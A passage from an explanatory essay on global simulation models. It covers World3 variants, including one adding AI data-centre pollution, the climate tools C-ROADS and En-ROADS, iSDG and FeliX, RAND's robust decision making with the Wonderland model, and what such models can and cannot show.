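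This is a fair defence of including the feedback, since leaving it out would mean assuming that public anger has no effect on policy. The World3 team defended its guess about pollution and health in the same way. But the defence supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the 2025 paper's abstract, which says that today's dominant policies are "likely" to produce rising tension and declining wellbeing. The model can show that this outcome is consistent with a set of assumptions. To call it likely, the team would need evidence for the strength of the links and the weights in the index.

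Publishing the equations lets any reader find and correct errors in them. For instance, the printed equation for atmospheric carbon dioxide adds the gas from decaying methane twice. The extra amount is about 0.9 billion tonnes in 1980, too little to change the main results.

### World3 with three income groups

In his master's thesis, *Intégration d'une dimension sociale dans World3*, Pablo Kessous (2026) divided World3's population into three income groups with different levels of industrial consumption, instead of treating everyone as an average person. He used carbon emissions as evidence of how much more the rich consume. In his version of the model, an index of the groups' combined demand changes investment in industry.

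Kessous ran World3's familiar scenarios with a population that grows richer, grows poorer or becomes more middle class. In the runs where everyone gets richer, ecological collapse comes sooner. When everyone gets poorer, the physical system becomes more resilient, but essential social functions suffer. He concluded that people in a materially poorer world could still have a decent life if they planned the economy and gave priority to farming, health, education and research.

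The first result follows almost directly from the model's structure, because richer groups consume more industrial goods. The simulation can show how much sooner the collapse comes, but it is not independent evidence that wealth causes collapse. The conclusion about planning also depends on whether societies would protect schools and hospitals while industry shrank.

Kessous lists several weaknesses. The added investment does not fully respect the balance of materials and energy, the model may count some consumption twice, and each group's consumption coefficient stays constant. The constant coefficient matters most over a century, because a rich future household with an electric car and solar power may put much less pressure on the environment than one with the same income today.

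### World3 with data centres

Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact*, added the growth of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) to World3-03. They wanted to find out whether the model could represent computing at all. World3-03 has two sources of persistent pollution, industry and agriculture, and they added a third:

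AI pollution = industrial output × share spent on AI × (carbon factor + electronic waste factor) × conversion factor

The carbon and waste factors fall over time as computers become more efficient and manufacturers recycle more, but only to a fixed minimum. Guliyeva and colleagues changed nothing else and compared the result with the model's main run.

| Year | Change in persistent pollution | Change in ecological footprint |
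|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.9% | +0.01% |
| 2040 | +3.8% | +8.4% |
| 2060 | +21.7% | +7.1% |
| 2080 | +37.3% | +3.8% |
| 2100 | +45.4% | +10.7% |

Pollution peaks later than in the main run and only 4% higher. The percentage differences are large at the end of the century because pollution in the main run has fallen by then, so the same extra amount is a larger share of it.

Guliyeva and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. They used mid-range values from sources that can differ tenfold, derived some numbers indirectly, and warned readers to treat the output as illustrative. They left out AI's possible effects on productivity, land and minerals, which could matter at least as much as pollution.

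In their test, adding a source of pollution increased pollution, which shows that the extra equation works but is little evidence of how much harm data centres will do. World3's industrial sector already generates pollution from the resources it uses, presumably including those that go into computers, so the new term may count some of that pollution twice. The conversion factor also treats carbon dioxide as persistent pollution, which causes the same difficulty as in the refits of World3.

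### C-ROADS and En-ROADS

Two climate simulators rely less on their equations. Climate Interactive, an American non-profit organisation, developed both with MIT and the software company Ventana Systems. C-ROADS estimates how much the world would warm if every country kept its promises, a question that came up in climate negotiations.

Users enter future emissions for groups of countries. The model tracks carbon as it moves between the air, plants, soils and layers of the ocean, and calculates temperature and sea level up to 2100. It replaces World3's single pollutant with substances that scientists measure. Using the model also corrects the common belief that carbon dioxide in the air stops rising as soon as emissions stop growing, which confuses a stock with a flow.

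C-ROADS simulations start in 1850, so its developers can compare the results with long records of carbon dioxide and temperature, and with larger climate models. American negotiators have used it to add up countries' pledges, and teachers use it in a role-playing exercise about climate talks. Population, economic growth and emissions are inputs to the model, so it does not explain why countries emit what they do.

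En-ROADS calculates emissions from the energy system. It treats the world as one region and represents coal, oil, gas, nuclear power, renewables and the equipment that uses energy. Prices affect which sources people choose, and new technologies get cheaper with experience. Economists had criticized World3 for leaving out these responses. Users move sliders for policies such as a carbon price and see the results within seconds, which makes the model popular in workshops for legislators and companies.

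In En-ROADS, policies take effect slowly because equipment such as power stations lasts for decades. If coal plants last 30 years on average and a constant fraction of them close each year, 72% of existing plants would still be running ten years after a ban on new ones, and 37% after thirty years. The lifetimes of power stations are well documented, but how companies and voters would respond to a very high carbon price is much less certain, because few countries have tried one.

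### iSDG and FeliX

The Millennium Institute, a research organisation in Washington, built iSDG from an older national planning model, Threshold 21, to help governments plan for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The model has 30 sectors, ten each for society, the economy and the environment. Its stocks include population by age, schools, roads, farmland and forests. Users change taxes and spending, and the model estimates progress towards all 17 goals.

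iSDG represents one country at a time, which avoids World3's global averages and gives the results to someone who can act on them. The modellers fit it to each country's own statistics. They have applied it to Tanzania and Ivory Coast, among others, and the Earth4All initiative used it alongside its own model for Kenya. The narrower boundary has a cost that Forrester's city model also had: the outside world is an input. A country can plan to export more in iSDG without the model asking what happens if all its neighbours do the same.

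FeliX still covers the whole world. Researchers at IIASA, the institute that had reviewed the rival world models of the 1970s, first used it to estimate the benefits of better Earth observation. It runs from 1900 to 2100 and has eight sectors: population, economy, energy, land use, water, carbon, climate and biodiversity. Unlike World3, it distinguishes between fuels, allows renewables to replace them, and models carbon dioxide separately from other pollution. The first version treated the world as one region, and a later version has five.

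IIASA's modellers compare FeliX with historical data such as population, energy use and farmland. They have also used it to study how people might switch to eating less meat. In these simulations, people change their diets partly because others around them have done so. The effects of diet on land use and emissions are fairly well measured, but the strength of social imitation is far less certain, as is the effect of social trust in the Earth4All model.

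### What data can check

A model with a narrow question has more of its result open to comparison with data.

| Model | Main question | What records can check | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-ROADS | How much warming follows from given emissions? | Carbon and temperature since 1850 | Future emissions |
| En-ROADS | How do energy policies change emissions? | Energy use, costs and equipment lifetimes | Responses to untried policies |
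| iSDG | What does a country gain from its spending? | National statistics | Changes in the outside world |
| FeliX | How do land, energy and climate affect one another? | Population, land and energy data | Future changes in behaviour |
| Earth4All | Can wellbeing rise without wrecking the environment? | Population, output and energy data | Trust, tension and the weights in the index |

But a narrow model can leave the hardest part of the question to its user. C-ROADS can calculate the difference in warming between two emissions paths well, but its user has to guess which path governments will take. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by very roughly 0.45°C, so emitting 40 billion tonnes a year for 75 years would add about 1.35°C, and emitting half as much would add about 0.7°C.

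Earth4All is meant to include at least part of that choice by making reform depend on how people feel about their lives. This describes the problem more completely, and any real forecast of warming needs some view of politics. But the added equations only move the uncertainty about politics, without reducing it, from a visible input, the emissions path, to coefficients inside the model that few users will examine.

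C-ROADS is the better tool for a government that wants to know how much a given emissions cut would reduce warming. Earth4All is more useful to a researcher choosing what to measure next, because surveys could test its claim that reforms slow down when people stop seeing their lives improve.

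## Using models whose parameters are unknown

Past data cannot determine the values of the parameters that control when growth ends in World3 and what ends it. Critics therefore consider such models too uncertain to guide decisions, and they are right about decisions that depend on a forecast. But a government can still use a model to choose between two policies if one does better than the other for almost any value of the unknown parameters.

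In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) of the RAND Corporation built a method on this idea. They listed *The Limits to Growth* among well-known failures of prediction, which was premature, because industry in the standard run does not peak until about 2015. They complained more fairly that, in general, nobody can prove which structure is right for a model of the next century, so anyone who dislikes a forecast can point to something the model leaves out. They used "deep uncertainty" for cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of its outcomes.

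### Robust decision making

Traditional decision analysis needs a model, a set of probabilities and a measure of success before it can start. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* argues that this requirement strongly limits the method's usefulness. RAND's alternative starts with exploratory modelling, in which each model run is an experiment that shows how the world would behave if a particular set of guesses were right.

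Robust decision making uses these experiments to compare policies. The analysts list the possible policies, the uncertain inputs and the standards by which different people would judge the results. A computer simulates each policy under many combinations of these inputs. The analysts choose a policy that does tolerably well under most combinations, and the computer searches for those under which it fails. They then design a policy that addresses those failures and repeat the search.

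The method measures failure by regret:

regret = best score of any listed policy in a future − this policy's score in that future

The scores below are invented and stand for the average yearly improvement in people's lives, in percent, with regrets in brackets. In the first future, technology cleans up pollution without help. In the second, pollution threatens a collapse and removing it is cheap. In the third, removing pollution costs more than it is worth.

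| Policy | Clean growth | Cheap clean-up | Costly clean-up | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 3.0 (0) | 0.5 (2.0) | 1.0 (0) | 2.0 |
| Crash programme | 2.0 (1.0) | 2.5 (0) | −0.5 (1.5) | 1.5 |
| Clean-up with a spending limit | 2.8 (0.2) | 2.0 (0.5) | 0.8 (0.2) | 0.5 |

A forecaster who was sure of any one future would reject the spending limit, because some other policy always does better, but the limit never does much worse than the best policy.

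Probabilities are needed only in the last step. If p is the chance of the cheap clean-up future, taking no action has an average regret of 2.0p, and the spending limit has one of 0.2 × (1 − p) + 0.5p. Taking no action has the lower average regret only if p is below about 12%, so someone who puts p at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% can agree on the spending limit.

### The Wonderland model

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on Wonderland, a small model by the economist Warren Sanderson. Its four stocks are population, output per person, natural capital (the health of the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1) and pollution per unit of output. The last of these falls by a fixed percentage each year, called the decoupling rate. Yearly pollution is:

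pollution = population × output per person × pollution per unit of output

If population grows by 1% a year, output per person by 2% and the decoupling rate is 1%, pollution grows by about 2% a year and doubles in 35 years.

Natural capital, z, follows this rule:

yearly change in ln(z / (1 − z)) = δ × z^ρ − ω × pollution

The parameters δ, ρ and ω determine how much pollution nature can absorb. Beyond that amount, natural capital, z, falls, though this is hard to notice at first. If the right-hand side stays at −0.1, z drops from 0.99 to 0.97 after ten years, 0.93 after twenty, 0.64 after forty and 0.20 after sixty. Low natural capital shrinks the economy and raises the death rate.

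In *Avoiding Chaos in Wonderland*, Kohring compared two futures that differ only in the decoupling rate. Population and output per person grow similarly in both for about 90 years. Then the environment and the economy collapse in the future with a 1% rate. He found that, with the other parameters fixed, a rate of about 3.85% separates lasting growth from collapse.

Kohring also found that long-run growth is best when the pollution tax is just high enough to prevent the collapse. A government could set that tax only if it knew all the other parameters, and the RAND team assumed that it would not know them.

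### Sixteen failures and a safety valve

The team divided Wonderland into rich countries and the rest of the world, which gave the model 43 uncertain inputs. They scored each run by the average yearly improvement in income and length of life. They used four versions of this score, for rich countries or the whole world, with or without natural capital. The twentieth century scores 2.1% on the world version without natural capital, and the 1930s and 1940s alone score less than 1%, so a regret of one percentage point is serious.

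The first policies raised the decoupling rate by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region, giving 16 combinations. All 16 failed badly in some futures. The mild ones did too little where the economy grew faster than technology could clean up its pollution, and the aggressive ones wasted money where the problem was going away without them. The team then designed policies that would change in response to events.

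| Policy | Rule | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slight Speed-Up | Add 1 point to decoupling everywhere | Growth outpaces decoupling |
| Crash Effort | Add 2 points in rich countries and 4 elsewhere | Technology would have been enough |
| No Increase | Make decoupling match economic growth by 2010, at any cost | Clean-up in poorer countries costs several times more than in the past |
| Safety Valve | Same target, but spend no more than 1% of output | Clean-up is costly and pollution causes deadly epidemics |

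In the future where the No Increase policy performs worst, clean-up in poorer countries costs about ten times its historical level, and the policy ruins their economies. The world's score is −7%, compared with 6% under a policy that sets a target only in rich countries.

Slight Speed-Up shows the danger of relying on a few runs. It did well in all three futures that the team adapted from the Global Scenario Group, an international group of environmental researchers, but failed in many of the others. The twelve runs in *The Limits to Growth* are also too few to be a reliable test of policy.

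To test Safety Valve, the team drew 5,000 combinations of inputs spread across their ranges and dropped more than half because they gave implausible populations for 2050. In 51 of the remaining 2,278 futures, Safety Valve had a regret above two points. The team then asked how likely those 51 would have to be before another policy became the better choice. If each is φ times as likely as any other future, then:

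average regret = (2,227 × regret where it succeeds + 51φ × regret where it fails) / (2,227 + 51φ)

Safety Valve remained the better choice until φ was nearly 10, at which point the 51 futures have a combined chance of about 19%. A decision maker therefore has to judge only whether the combined chance of these futures is above or below about one in five.

RAND experts then suggested surprises, such as an epidemic or a technological breakthrough that doubled the decoupling rate from 2030. When technological breakthroughs were included, Safety Valve failed in 61 of 2,264 futures, and the critical value of φ fell to about 5, which corresponds to a combined chance of 12%.

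Lempert and colleagues made no policy recommendation, because Wonderland leaves out options such as education and research. But their preference for adjustable policies probably applies outside Wonderland too. Like Forrester's servomechanisms, an adjustable policy can work even if the model is wrong, because it is corrected as new figures come in. This works only if the figures show a problem early enough to act on it. Safety Valve is adjusted in response to growth, decoupling and costs, which governments can measure every year. A policy triggered only by visible damage to natural capital would start too late.

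### A search for the best policy in World3

Costa-Alves and colleagues asked what policy would be best if their refitted World3 were correct. They used two objectives because people disagree about the goal. The first was high welfare, measured by multiplying population by an index of life expectancy, education and income. The second was a small ecological footprint, which World3 measures in land.

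World3 normally uses tables to divide industrial output. The researchers removed these rules and let a computer choose the shares for agriculture, services and consumption, with the rest reinvested in industry. It chose each share at ten dates, one per decade from 2010 to 2100, making 30 numbers in all. A 25-year delay smoothed the changes, so only a third of a change took effect within ten years. The computer searched for policies where doing better on one objective would mean doing worse on the other.

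| Policy | Share of the highest possible welfare | Share of the possible footprint reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Highest welfare | 100% | None |
| Middle policy | Over 90% | About half |
| Lowest footprint | About 60% | All |

The first reductions in footprint therefore lower welfare only slightly, but the last ones lower it a lot. The footprint varies by only about a fifth between the two extremes, so the middle policy cuts it by roughly a tenth. The optimised policies achieved much more welfare than the model's usual rules did with the same footprint.

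All the optimised policies put less into industry than the usual rules do. Towards the low-footprint end, the share of industrial output reinvested falls from about half to almost nothing, and most of the difference goes to consumption. Slower industrial growth reduces pollution and land conversion. This agrees with the 1976 finding that slower investment can prevent collapse in World3, but it is not independent evidence, since both results come from the same equations.

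The footprint is lowest when the population falls, because fewer people use less land. The population falls because food production shrinks along with industry, which shortens lives. Choosing a policy only by its footprint would therefore favor one that causes hunger.

Both objectives also discount the future by 2% a year, so a gain or loss 50 years ahead counts about 36% as much as one today, and one 100 years ahead about 13%. The first half of the century therefore carries almost three quarters of the total weight, compared with 62% at a discount rate of 1%. Costa-Alves and colleagues accept that the choice of rate is normative and that a lower one would favour the long term. Neither objective includes anything after 2100, so leaving ore or working factories for 2101 does not improve the result.

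They say that World3 is not detailed enough to guide practical environmental policy, partly because it has no detail on energy technology. The middle policy is best understood as showing that a trade-off can be much less harsh than its two extremes suggest.

### Limits of both methods

Heath and colleagues ran World3 a million times with different parameters, but varying a model's parameters does not change its structure. RAND's surprises changed Wonderland's equations, but people had to think of each surprise first. Running the same policies in several models with different structures would be a stronger test, although the models could still all leave out the same thing.

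The ranges are also judgements. The RAND team kept futures with 7 to 15 billion people in the poorer countries in 2050, while current projections for the whole world are close to 10 billion. Such choices affect how often a policy appears to fail. Suppose a policy fails whenever the cost of clean-up is more than five times its historical level. If the analysts draw costs evenly from one to six times that level, the policy fails in 20% of futures. If they draw from one to ten times, it fails in 56%. The 51 failures in 2,278 futures are therefore not evidence that Safety Valve has a 2% chance of failing.

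Analysts can also discard a future because their favourite policy does badly in it. In the worst case for the Safety Valve policy, leaders in poorer countries ignore repeated epidemics. Lempert and colleagues called this behaviour perverse and suggested that participants in a real study might reject such a future, but warned that perverse things do sometimes happen.

One weakness of regret is that it depends on which policies are compared. Suppose the invented example had a fourth policy that scored 5 in the cheap clean-up future and terribly in the others. The spending limit's largest regret would rise to 3.0 and the crash programme's only to 2.5, so their ranking would reverse even though nobody would choose the new policy. A policy can also have low regret in a future where it does disastrously. In Safety Valve's worst future, even the best policy scores −2%.

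A more serious problem with optimisation is that it favours policies the model overrates. Suppose ten policies are equally good and the model's estimate of each has an independent error of 5%. The one that looks best will, on average, look almost 8% better than it is. An optimiser that searches thousands of policies has many more chances to find such errors.

This may have happened in the World3 search. The refitted model's resource stock, which comes from proved reserves, is probably too small. Industrial investment then leads to scarcity too soon, and some of the advice to invest less may come from that error. The researchers also held the fitted constants fixed, although other sets of constants matched the past about equally well. Testing their 18 main policies with a thousand of these sets would take 18,000 runs, far fewer than Heath and colleagues made, and would show whether the middle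 policy still does well when the constants are wrong.

Neither method settles who should choose the goals. *Limits to Modeling (2024)* argues that World3 and its successors often lack transparency, regional context and contributions from the people their results affect. The last point is a fair criticism of the RAND exercise, in which RAND's own experts stood in for the public. The paper recommends more deliberation with the people affected and more use of qualitative models. Deliberation can improve the choice of goals and reveal links missing from a model, but it can't show how much pollution nature will absorb.

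### Which uses survive

| Use | Does it survive these objections? |
|---|---|
| Finding omitted feedbacks | Yes |
| Testing whether a plan is consistent | Yes |
| Learning how stocks, flows and delays behave | Yes, if users can see and change the structure |
| Finding futures in which a policy fails | Partly |
| Choosing the best settings for a policy | No |
| Giving the date or probability of a collapse | No |

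A rough model can reveal a missing feedback by producing a result that makes no sense. In the World3 search, resources kept running down whatever the policy, which points to the model's lack of substitutes. In Wonderland, simulated leaders ignored epidemics, which shows that the model's rules for future decisions need work. In both cases, the researchers learned something about the model without having to trust its numbers.

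Testing whether a plan's targets are consistent requires few uncertain parameters. Suppose a government plans for population growth of 1% a year, growth in output per person of 2%, and a 1% yearly fall in pollution. Under Wonderland's pollution equation, pollution per unit of output must then fall by about 4% a year. If the plan's technology programme achieves only a 2% yearly fall, pollution will rise, whatever the limits of nature are. The planners would still have to justify the assumption that 4% is achievable, which the calculation cannot show.

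A model used for teaching only needs to get the relevant mechanism right. The risk is that users may come to trust the simulated world as a whole, a concern Recht raised about Forrester's models. Letting users add a missing feedback loop and watch the result change is a good protection against this.

Searching for failures gives stronger evidence against a policy than for one. A single believable future in which a policy does great harm is a reason to redesign it, even if nobody knows how likely that future is. Finding no such future may only mean that the model cannot produce it. The method is more dependable where decision makers have good records and can revise their plans. Lempert (2015) lists Colorado River basin management among the method's later applications, and water managers there can compare simulations with long records of the river's flow.

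The last two uses in the table need numbers that nobody has. The best share of output to reinvest in industry depends on the size of the resource stock, the cost of extracting the last of it, and the weight given to people in 2100. The date and probability of a collapse also depend on the size of the stock and the extraction cost. The probability depends as well on how likely the model's structure is to be right, and running the model more times can't measure that.
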